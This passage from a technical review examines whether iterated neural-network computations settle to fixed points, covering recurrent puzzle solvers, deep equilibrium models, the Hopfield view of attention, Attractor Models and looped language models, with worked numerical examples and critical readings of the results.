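This guarantees shrinking only when s is below 2|λ|/L². Fein-Ashley's version of the theorem states a decay of exp(λns) after n sufficiently small steps, but that rate doesn't follow in general, because the correction can also rotate the state. For example, a correction in the plane might pull the state towards zero at rate 1 while turning it at rate 10. Then λ = −1 and L² = 101, so the steps must be shorter than about 0.02. Over one unit of time, the continuous equation shrinks every distance to 37% of its original size, but a 32-layer network taking steps of 1/32 increases every distance by 76%.

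Fein-Ashley tested the contraction result on a ten-dimensional linear system chosen to be stable, not on a trained transformer. Current language models don't meet the condition. Most normalize the state before each sublayer, an update that *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) writes as h + f(LN(h)), where LN is the normalization. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, two states that differ only in length are identical after normalization, so they receive the same correction. The left side of the condition is then zero, while a negative λ requires it to be below zero. Such a sublayer can't bring these two states closer together, whatever its weights.

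Because a difference in the state's length barely affects the prediction, the layers could still converge in a weaker sense, with a disturbance shrinking relative to the state. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports this in GPT-2 Small, where relative error shrank at all 11 transitions between layers. The absolute error could still grow. In the strongest case, the squared error grew about 31-fold while the squared length of the state grew 123-fold. The relative error shrank because the layers added so much to the state, and layers that each added a fixed vector would have the same effect if those vectors were large enough.

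In an earlier study, *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery more directly by moving the state to a different point and following it through the remaining layers. When they moved it in the middle layers, it tended to return towards its usual path. They chose the new points and plotted the paths using only the few directions in which states vary most, so the plots would not show a disturbance that persisted in other directions.

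## Recurrent puzzle solvers that improve with extra steps

The chess network stops after its last layer, whether or not it ranks the right move first. A network whose layers share weights can keep running, so researchers can test whether more steps improve its answers. They usually train it on small puzzles with a limited number of steps, then give it larger puzzles and more steps without changing the weights. If the network has learned a rule that improves any partial answer, the extra steps should let it solve puzzles it couldn't solve in the original number of steps.

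### Small puzzles in training, larger ones in the test

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues ran this experiment on prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and, at each position, outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1, 0, 0, 1 the correct output is 1, 1, 1, 0. Changing any bit flips the output at that position and every later one, so the last output depends on the whole string.

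Residual networks with one shared block, trained on 32-bit strings, solved 35% of 40-bit strings with 11 repetitions of the block, compared with 23% for ordinary residual networks of the same depth. With more repetitions, accuracy on longer strings rose above 90%. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% after five extra repetitions.

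Some of the extra steps only carry information. Each layer combines neighbouring positions, so the first bit of a long string can affect the last output only after many layers. But the ordinary networks did much worse than recurrent ones that could carry information equally far, so this distance alone doesn't explain the gain. In one example, the recurrent network settled the early bits first and the last bits at the end, like a program keeping a running count as it moves through the string.

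### What happens when a network runs too long

Schwarzschild and colleagues scored each network at the step where it was most confident, which partly hid a weakness. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) showed that the accuracy of these early networks collapsed when they ran for far more steps than in training. The researchers called this overthinking. The networks received the puzzle only as a starting state, so they could not recover any details they lost in later steps.

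Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first was input injection, which they call recall. At every repetition, the network receives the original puzzle again along with its current state. The second was progressive training. The training program runs the network for a random number of steps, then treats the resulting state as a new starting point and runs it for a further random number of steps. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error at the end, ignoring the first run of steps when it computes the gradient. The network therefore learns to continue from half-finished and partly wrong states, and it can't learn behaviour that works only at a particular step.

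With both input injection and progressive training, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the older design solved none. Input injection mattered more on this task. Networks with injection alone reached the same accuracy in about twice as many steps, but those with progressive training alone solved only a handful of strings. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% and those with injection alone solved 83%. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Accuracy stayed flat when these networks ran for more steps.

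The networks also recovered from severe disturbances. After a network had solved a 13×13 maze, Bansal and colleagues set its whole state to zero, and it solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. The networks could recover because they received the puzzle again at each step. These results are much stronger evidence of recovery than self-repair in language models, where most of the state survives the ablation.

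Extra steps also help some networks that choose a series of actions. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets in which one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network solved more levels when it ran for extra steps on the opening position before its first move. A gradually improving plan would produce a higher success rate, but the higher rate doesn't show that the internal state settles.

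### The same end from any start

Anil and colleagues proposed that path independence is the property that lets a network benefit from extra steps. A path-independent process converges to the same result from any starting point. For example, repeatedly applying x → (x + 1)/2 brings any starting number closer to 1, so running it longer improves the result. By contrast, running a weather simulation for longer doesn't improve its forecast for a given day.

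They measure path independence with the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two puzzles, A and B, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the network on each puzzle from a state of all zeros. Call the end states a and b.
2. Run it on A again, starting from b, and on B again, starting from a. Call the new end states a′ and b′.
3. Calculate the cosine between a and a′ and the cosine between b and b′, and average them.

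A score of 1 means that the swapped starts made no difference to the direction of the end states. But the swap tests only a few starting states, and the score would also be high if the end states for all puzzles pointed in similar directions. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimizer to search for the starting states that changed the result most. They did this for networks with low and high scores:

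| Network and puzzle | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start | Accuracy from worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring, 13×13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| High-scoring, 13×13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Low-scoring, 64-bit strings | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| High-scoring, 64-bit strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The last column is the most convincing, because similar-looking end states could raise the score but could not produce the right answers.

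Anil and colleagues then compared networks that differed in depth, learning rate and training method. When the networks ran for much longer than in training, those with higher scores were more accurate on strings of up to 256 bits and mazes of up to 25×25. Networks with low scores often got worse with extra steps, even on puzzles of the size they had trained on.

To test whether path independence causes the accuracy, they retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in several ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of steps, raised both the path-independence score and accuracy. Penalizing agreement between end states from different starts lowered both. Some networks trained from random starts with only six steps did poorly at six steps but solved every 32-bit string and nearly every 64-bit string when run for longer.

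These interventions support the hypothesis, but they also have other effects. Randomizing the starting point and the number of steps gives the network more varied states to learn from, which could raise accuracy by itself, and the penalty competes with the goal of solving the puzzle.

### Right answers from a state that keeps moving

Path independence doesn't require a fixed point. Anil and colleagues found that on some mazes the state ended in a limit cycle while the decoded answer stayed correct. Consecutive states in these cycles differed by only about 0.5–1.5% of the state's length.

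Bansal and colleagues had concluded from shrinking updates that their networks reached fixed points. To check this, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran one of these maze networks for 3,400 steps. On 39×39 mazes, all 100 runs ended up alternating between two states. Even on 9×9 mazes, only 15 of 100 runs reached a fixed point. The network still solved every test maze up to 99×99 when given 3,000 steps. A network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point in these tests but made mistakes on mazes larger than 59×59. Reaching a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

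Knutson and colleagues also identified a simple algorithm, called dead-end filling, that the first network seems to imitate. It repeatedly closes any square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the solution. The number of open squares falls with each pass until no dead ends are left, so the algorithm improves a quantity that can be specified in advance. On 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including in many cases where the output was wrong.

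The wrong outputs occur because a loop contains no dead ends. Dead-end filling leaves the loop open, and so does the network, however many extra steps it takes. None of its training mazes had loops, so training never penalized this. The training mazes also always started at a dead end. When the start had several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling can solve these mazes, so the network imitates it only incompletely. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on some mazes with loops, overall accuracy improved, but the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes.

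### Sudden solutions on Sudoku

Two small networks from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), apply repeated steps to harder puzzles. Each updates two internal states, with the puzzle available throughout. TRM updates both states with the same small network, which has about 7 million weights in a version with attention. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55% of new puzzles from the difficult set Sudoku-Extreme, and TRM solved about 85%. The test puzzles were no larger than the training puzzles, so these scores don't measure extrapolation to larger ones.

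*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) compared recurrent networks with an ordinary forward pass on Sudoku. A network of 42 different blocks solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. A network of the same depth that repeated two blocks 21 times solved 94.5% of the training puzzles and 32.6% of new ones. Running 16 times as many steps and scoring intermediate answers during training raised accuracy on new puzzles to 74.7%. Weight sharing alone helped the network generalize, but most of the gain required training designed for long runs. Ordinary language models have no such training, which may be why repeating their layers usually makes them worse.

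HRM's training method computes the error after each group of steps but sends the gradient back through only the latest group. Its designers justified this shortcut by assuming that the state stops changing once the answer is right. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that this assumption held on hard Sudokus. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, HRM often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it remained stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set removed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

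Ren and Liu also tracked the loss at each step. Averaged over many puzzles, it fell smoothly. On a single hard puzzle, it typically fell to a moderate level, stayed there for many steps, and then either dropped suddenly to zero or never fell further. The average is smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times, so it doesn't show that any one answer improves gradually. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gradual refinement on Sudoku and one dominant update on mazes, but its population-level analysis could hide sudden drops in the same way.

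The same jump appears in TRM's internal state. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The version with attention solved 59.2% within 16 steps and 87.5% within 512. The version without attention went from 74.4% to 91.9%. In both versions, more than two thirds of the apparent failures at 16 steps were therefore unfinished computations. In the attention version, the state that holds the answer typically changed by 24% just before a late solution and by 88% at the solving step. After that, the changes were much smaller. This version solved 875 puzzles and lost the solution to only 16 of them, each time temporarily.

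The update is not strictly a contraction near the solved states. In the attention version, a small disturbance along the state's own direction of movement typically shrank to less than a third of its size in one step, but a disturbance in the worst direction grew about 27-fold. Krishna and colleagues found that after 16 steps, such worst-case disturbances had shrunk to about a tenth of their original size in the attention version but were still almost twice their original size in the other version. The attention version therefore recovers even from the worst small disturbances, but it is unclear whether the other version does.

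### Wrong answers that hold

Some runs settle on the wrong answer. Ren and Liu found Sudokus for which HRM has both a correct and an incorrect fixed point, each of which attracts nearby states. To explain the incorrect ones, they counted how often digits repeat within a row, column or box, a count that is zero for a legal solution. In their example, the count rises slightly on the direct path from the wrong fixed point to the right one before it falls to zero. An update that reduced the count would get stuck at the wrong fixed point, as gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum. Unlike the training loss, the count doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a network could in principle calculate it during a forward pass. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes this count.

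Krishna and colleagues found that when TRM had not solved a Sudoku after 512 steps, its state was typically still changing a great deal rather than settled on a wrong answer. But *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that neither extra steps nor random disturbances could fix, because the state had converged on a wrong answer. It also reports that extra steps helped TRM much less on other puzzles than on Sudoku. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For the long runs, the final answer was selected from those produced along the way, using either TRM's own stopping score or a program that checks the rules. The last three puzzles involve shading squares on a grid.

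| Puzzle | Standard run | 6,400 steps, TRM's score chooses | 6,400 steps, checker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 85.1 | 91.6 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 84.3 | 87.8 |

Outside Sudoku, thousands of extra steps produced few new solutions, and TRM sometimes scored a wrong answer higher than a right one. A checker avoids that mistake, but is only available because these puzzles are small and have exact rules.

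Settling can be an even worse guide to whether an answer is correct. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports that when TRM is run on ARC, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, it settles but gets only 1.3% of them right. In the same paper, a network without input injection settled immediately by leaving its state unchanged, and solved nothing.

Training can make settling a better sign of correctness. Huang and colleagues trained a TRM-style network from random starting states and added a little noise at each step. They ran it from 128 starts and chose the run whose state was changing least at the end. With the modified training, choosing this way worked at least as well as a majority vote among the runs, whereas with the original TRM it could do worse than the vote. With 64 steps per run, multiple starts raised accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8% on Sudoku and from 88.9% to 93.0% on mazes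 with a single solution.

Restarting doesn't remove a wrong fixed point, because the update rule stays the same. Shi and colleagues change the rule by changing the puzzle. Their program writes a guessed digit into an empty cell, or relabels the digits, and runs TRM again from the start. For small networks on 4×4 Sudoku, they gave a computer-assisted proof that changing the input can eliminate a wrong fixed point. Their method solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme without a checker. An ordinary program outside the network runs this search over options, using TRM's scores to decide which guesses to pursue.

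## Deep equilibrium models: outputs defined as fixed points

The recurrent puzzle solvers run for a chosen number of steps, and researchers then check whether the state has settled. In a deep equilibrium model, settling is part of the definition. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, had observed that language models with tied weights tend towards a fixed point as they repeat their block. They replaced the stack of layers with the equation

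z* = f(z*, x).

Here x is the input, f is one block of ordinary layers, and z* is the fixed point. A numerical solver searches for a state z where the gap, f(z, x) − z, is close to zero, so the model has no set number of layers. A final layer then turns z* into a prediction.

### Finding the fixed point

A model whose state is a single number shows how the solvers work. Let f(z, x) = wz + x, with weight w = 0.5 and input x = 1. The fixed point is 2, because 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. The simplest solver applies f repeatedly. Starting from 0, it reaches 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the distance to 2 at each step.

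Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates from past steps how the gap changes with the state. When the state is a single number, the method fits a line through the last two gaps and moves to where the line reaches zero. The gap is 1 at z = 0 and 0.5 at z = 1, so the line reaches zero at z = 2. Anderson acceleration has since become popular, partly because it needs less computation, according to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025). It combines the last few outputs of f, using weights that bring the combined gap as close to zero as possible. Here the weights are −1 and 2, and −f(0) + 2f(1) is again 2. Real blocks aren't linear, so the solvers need more steps, up to about 30 in the early language models.

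These solvers can also find fixed points that applying the block repeatedly would miss. With w = 3, the fixed point is −0.5, but repeated application from 0 gives 1, 4, 13 and so on. Broyden's method uses the gaps between input and output at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 3, to jump to −0.5. The state settles there only because of the solver, since the block would move any nearby state further away. The gap also grows before it vanishes. Bai and colleagues saw a milder case in practice, where a deep stack of repeated transformer layers oscillated around a fixed point that the solver found without trouble.

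On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an equilibrium transformer with 172 million weights reached a perplexity of 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a 16-layer transformer of similar size. It used 2.7 GB of memory in training, while the 16-layer transformer used 8.5 GB. But an equilibrium transformer took about 2.8 times as long to train as a comparable 18-layer network and 1.8 times as long to run.

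### The gradient at a fixed point

Ordinary training stores the state after every layer, because the gradient has to pass back through all of them. An equilibrium model needs only z*. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) with respect to a weight θ gives

dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂z) · dz*/dθ,

and collecting the terms in dz*/dθ gives

dz*/dθ = (1 − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ.

For a state with many coordinates, ∂f/∂z is the block's Jacobian J, and the identity matrix I replaces the 1. The implicit function theorem justifies this step if f is smooth and I − J is invertible. *DEFlow* (2026), which uses equilibrium models for reinforcement learning, also states this invertibility condition.

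In the example with w = 0.5, ∂f/∂z is 0.5 and ∂f/∂w is z*, which is 2, so the fixed point moves at a rate of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 per unit of w. As a check, raising w to 0.51 moves the fixed point to 1/0.49, or about 2.04. If the target is 3 and the loss is (z* − 3)², then at z* = 2 the loss changes by −2 per unit of z*, and so by −8 per unit of w. Training raises w to ⅔, where the fixed point is 3.

Inverting the matrix takes too much computation for a large model, so the program solves u = uJ + v instead, where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to z*. This is another fixed-point problem, but it is linear. In the example, the equation is u = 0.5u − 2, so u = −4, and multiplying by ∂f/∂w = 2 again gives a gradient of −8. A approximation that needs less computation sets u = v, which gives a gradient of −4, with the right direction but half the size. All of these formulas require the solver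 to have reached z*. If it stops early, the gradient is wrong by an unknown amount.

### When there is exactly one fixed point

A block may have no fixed point, or several. For example, f(z, x) = max(0, wz + x) with w = 2 has two fixed points, 0 and 1, when x = −1, and none when x = 1. A contraction always has exactly one fixed point, but weaker conditions also guarantee this.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, gave a weaker condition for blocks of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a common nonlinearity such as max(0, ·). There must be a constant m > 0 such that, for every vector d,

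d · (d − Wd) ≥ m|d|².

For a single number, this requires w to be at most 1 − m, so w = −5 is allowed. With x = 3, the unique fixed point is 0.5, but plain iteration from 0 alternates between 3 and 0. Moving only a tenth of the way at each step, before applying max(0, ·), gives 0.3, 0.42, 0.468 and so on, approaching 0.5.

To keep training from breaking the condition, they build the weights as W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ from arbitrary matrices A and B. The −AᵀA term never raises d · Wd, and the contributions of the two B terms cancel. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) links monotone conditions of this kind to contraction in continuous time, which Fein-Ashley's theorem about transformer layers also relies on.

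Winston and Kolter's largest network, with about a million weights, classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They also trained smaller equilibrium models with Broyden's method. All of these diverged within a few epochs, including those whose weights guaranteed a unique fixed point, so the guarantee did not ensure that the solver would find it.

A unique fixed point doesn't imply refinement, either. Bai and colleagues proved that a single repeated layer with input injection can reproduce any ordinary network of L layers. The repeated layer's state has one slot for each original layer. Every step recomputes the first slot from the input and each other slot from the one before it. Whatever the starting state, the first slot is correct after one step, the second after two, and all of them after L steps, when they stop changing. This network is path independent, yet the last slot, which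 holds the answer, can contain nonsense until step L.

### Solver steps that grow during training

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of steps depends on how strongly the block contracts and how difficult the input is. Training tends to weaken the contraction. In the single-number example, w rose from 0.5 to ⅔, so plain iteration needs 18 steps instead of 10 to reduce the distance to the fixed point to a thousandth of its initial value.

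Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, describe the same trend across earlier models, including the monotone networks. Some models took more than three times as many solver steps by the end of training. Programs usually cap the number of these steps, so as training continues the solver stops further from the fixed point and the gradients get noisier. Small design changes could also make training fail; an equilibrium transformer with its normalization in a different place diverged after about 25,000 training steps.

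Their remedy adds a penalty on the size of the Jacobian at z*. The full matrix is far too large to store, so the program multiplies it by a random vector and penalizes the squared length of the result, which on average equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The table shows how the penalty affected the number of solver steps at test time.

| Task | Training | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
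| WikiText-103, perplexity | No penalty | 30 | 24.0 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | No penalty, stopped early | 12 | 29.2 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | Penalty | 12 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | No penalty | 17 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | No penalty, stopped early | 6 | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Penalty | 6 | 93.1% |

The penalty also stopped the transformer from diverging. With a medium penalty, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 85.8% after one solver step to 91.5% after two and 93.1% after six, so these models improve their answers over successive steps, at least on average. But a stronger penalty lowered the final accuracy, and Bai and colleagues say that the method reduces the growing instability without removing its cause. Some steps are unavoidable because information takes time to cross a large image, as it did along the bit strings of the prefix-sum task.

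### Solving, minimizing and being trained

Solving for a fixed point, minimizing an objective, and having been trained to minimize a loss are three different things that are easy to confuse. In the single-number model, the solver finds the fixed point at 2 before training, even though the target is 3. Training minimizes the loss by changing w, but the forward pass never uses the target.

The forward pass could still minimize some other objective. For a single number, one always exists. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, for example, z* is the lowest point of z²/4 − z. With two numbers there may be none. Consider the update

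z₁ → x₁ − ½z₂,  z₂ → x₂ + ½z₁.

This is a contraction with c = ½, so it converges from every start. But the correction doesn't follow the gradient of any objective, because its Jacobian would then have to be symmetric, with z₂ affecting the first correction exactly as z₁ affects the second. Here the effects are −½ and +½. The fixed point is more like the equilibrium of a two-player game, where each player's number is the best reply to the other's and the players share no objective. The B − Bᵀ part of Winston and Kolter's weights introduces the same kind of asymmetry, so their networks can have a unique solution without following the gradient of any objective.

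Each step of a contraction shrinks the gap between the layer's input and output to at most c times its previous size. Anyone can specify this gap in advance and compute it without knowing the answer. But it is zero at every fixed point, including the incorrect solutions on which some Sudoku networks settled.

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built layers that minimize an explicit objective. The output of an OptNet layer is the vector z that minimizes

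½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

These matrices and vectors can come from earlier layers or be learned directly. A standard solver finds the minimum, and the gradient comes from differentiating the optimality conditions at that point, as an equilibrium model differentiates its fixed-point equation. For example, suppose the layer minimizes ½z² − 3z subject to z ≤ h. The output is 2 when h = 2 and rises with h, but at h = 5 the output is 3 and small changes in h have no effect.

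Amos and Kolter trained an OptNet layer on 9,000 4×4 Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. The puzzle entered through the objective, which was otherwise fixed, and training adjusted the constraints Az = b. The layer learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted. Learning an objective from scratch can work poorly. On a signal-denoising task, a standard hand-designed objective had a test error of 16.5. An OptNet layer that started from this objective and tuned it lowered the error to 14.4, but one that started from random values had an error of 53.3. Computation grows with the cube of the number of variables, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables.

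Amos and Kolter proved that an OptNet layer can reproduce an ordinary layer of the form max(0, Wx + b). The ordinary layer's output is the vector without negative entries closest to Wx + b, so it minimizes a squared distance. The layer computes this output by setting negative entries to zero, without an iterative search. Knowing that an output minimizes some objective therefore doesn't show how the network computed it.

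### Attention as a step down an energy

Attention has a similar interpretation. A Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, stores a set of patterns and restores a damaged one by repeatedly lowering a quantity called its energy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, defined a version for continuous states. With stored patterns x₁ to x_N and state s, its energy is

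E(s) = ½|s|² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · s) + constant.

The update replaces s with a weighted average of the patterns, with weights proportional to exp(β xᵢ · s). The gradient of E is s minus this average, so the update is a gradient descent step of size 1, as *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) points out. Attention computes the same kind of average, with the query as the state and the keys as the patterns.

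Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1. The update is then s → tanh(βs). If β = 2 and the state starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.762, 0.909 and 0.949, approaching a fixed point at about 0.958. The energy falls from 0.408 to 0.352, 0.338 and 0.337. If β = 0.5, the state goes to 0, the average of the two patterns, so the network retrieves neither. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the energy always converges, and that a single update nearly completes the retrieval when the patterns are far enough apart.

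The match with attention is exact only under strict conditions. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives these as a single attention head and identity projection matrices. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) allows several heads with learned weights, but each head must use one matrix for both keys and values, and one for both queries and outputs. If the states at other positions also stay fixed, adding the attention output to the state is one gradient step on an energy function.

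That energy has no ½|s|² term, because the residual connection carries the old state forward in full. Without this term, the energy is concave and keeps falling as the state grows in a suitable direction, so it has no minimum. Ramsauer and colleagues included the term to prevent this. Leaving normalization aside, repeated steps of residual attention therefore have no minimum to approach, even when they lower the energy.

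Standard transformers aren't designed to meet these conditions. They learn the four matrices of each head separately, and each layer has its own weights, which would mean a different energy at each layer. The states at other positions also change from layer to layer. If the keys move along with the queries, descending a shared energy requires a second term that ordinary attention lacks, according to *Energy Transformer* (2023). Rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other models use, are a further complication, which is why Xu and colleagues replaced them.

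Training could still produce layers that follow some unknown energy. The layers' corrections would need nearly symmetric Jacobians, and Fernando and Guitchounts found little sign of this in Llama. They measured single tokens, so the result is stronger evidence about the feed-forward sublayers than about attention. Xu and colleagues showed that models with shared matrices, which meet the conditions for an energy, could match ordinary Llama-style models at a scale of hundreds of millions of weights. This energy concerns the state at one position, and is separate from the proposal that attention performs gradient steps on examples in the prompt.

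### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, combine an ordinary transformer with an equilibrium model. The transformer, called the backbone, produces a first guess y₀. A smaller module g then refines the guess to a fixed point,

y* = g(y* + y₀),

which Anderson acceleration finds, starting from y₀. Both y₀ and y* are vectors that the output layer can decode into a prediction.

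The guess has to be present at every step. In tests of models with 60 million weights, those that used it only as a starting state converged on 12.4% of tokens, compared with 99.7% for the full design. Starting the solver from zero instead of y₀ raised perplexity from 34.05 to 43.87, and only 71.3% of tokens converged. The starting state would make no difference if the solver always reached a unique fixed point, so these models are not fully path independent within the allowed number of steps.

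The main experiments compared Attractor Models with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, a looped language model. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Stated size | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

The largest Attractor Model had mixed results against a transformer with 1.3 billion weights that was trained on twice as much text. It scored higher on a core set of downstream tests (26.83 against 25.45) but lower on an extended set (15.42 against 15.90), and its perplexity was slightly worse (12.09 against 11.95). Training took 25–31% less computation than it did for Parcae.

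The model sizes are harder to compare than they appear in the table. The 770-million-weight Attractor Model has 37 layers, while the baselines with the same stated size have 18 layers of equal width. At all three sizes, the listed dimensions imply that the Attractor Model's layers have more than twice as many weights in total as the baselines' layers. This difference alone may explain some of its advantage.

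For puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad dropped the backbone and put their solver into TRM, the small recurrent puzzle solver. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, the resulting Attractor Model solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard, while TRM failed completely at that size. With 7 million weights, TRM did better, solving 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, compared with 54.3% and 46.7% for the Attractor Model. Krishna and colleagues got a Sudoku score similar to the larger Attractor Model's by running a small TRM longer, though on a different sample of puzzles, so the solver's advantage on Sudoku may be small.

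In language modelling, the number of solver steps quickly fell to the allowed minimum during training, while it kept growing in an ordinary equilibrium model. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that the implicit gradient keeps the module a contraction, because (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. In the single-number model, this discourages w from crossing 1, but w can also cross −1, where 1/(1 − w) is only ½ and plain iteration starts to oscillate. For crossings away from 1, they appeal to the approximation u = v, but this contains no inverse and so never grows without limit. Some ordinary equilibrium models also diverged in training despite using the full gradient.

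After training, the solver is almost unnecessary, since decoding y₀ directly gives nearly the same perplexity and test scores as decoding y*. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. In their explanation, the loss depends on y*, but its gradient also reaches the backbone, which gradually learns to predict the solver's result. Without its solver, the smallest model did at least as well as Parcae after eight repetitions.

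A simpler explanation is that a large backbone learns to predict well by itself and the small module learns to leave its guess unchanged. In the paper's analysis, the module does this at the optimum, so the open question is whether training with the module improved the backbone. In the largest model, the backbone alone has 35 layers, nearly twice as many as the transformer it outperforms. Training that backbone without the module would settle the question, but the paper's ablations don't include this run. Under either explanation, the finished language model does nearly all of its predicting in ordinary layers with separate weights, and the fixed-point equation doesn't constrain how the state changes from one of those layers to the next.

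## Looped language models: where repeated layers settle and where they drift

Attractor Models solve for a fixed point directly, but most looped language models repeat their block a set number of times before predicting each token, whether or not the state has settled. Running the block more times shows whether the state would eventually settle.

### How the loops are built

Most looped models have three parts. A few opening layers turn the tokens into vectors e, a repeated block updates a running state h, and a few closing layers turn the final state into a prediction. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built Huginn this way in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion weights in eight layers, of which two are opening, four are repeated and two are closing, so a forward pass with 32 loops runs through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Huginn starts from a random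 h and receives e again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent on a function that depends on data, where every step needs the data as well as the current guess.

Three other models differ from Huginn in ways that affect whether the state settles:

| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Loops in training | Input injection | Normalizes the running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
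| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Yes | After every addition |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | After every loop |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | Yes | No |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | Yes | No |

The retrofitted Llama began as Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes the same kind of conversion for OLMo-2 1B. The researchers divide the trained layers into the three parts, then continue next-token training with a random number of loops at each step. The same weights can then run with few or many loops.

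Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, the loops mixed information between tokens until every position had the same state. In the second, the block learned to ignore its incoming state, so the model predicted text equally well after 1 loop and after 32. A block like this settles after one loop and reaches the same final state from any starting state, but it does no iterative refinement. A third run, with different normalization and a lower learning rate, produced the working model.

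### What happens over 128 loops

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran all four models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They tracked how far each layer's state was from its state at loop 128. This distance fell quickly and then stayed small in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

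Ouro's updates from one loop to the next also became small, but that alone doesn't show that it had settled, because small updates can add up. Steps of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, yet their total grows without limit.

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues also tested randomly initialized 12-layer models. None of the designs was stable without input injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization. In one design without injection, the state kept growing in length but stopped changing direction, which made it seem to converge.

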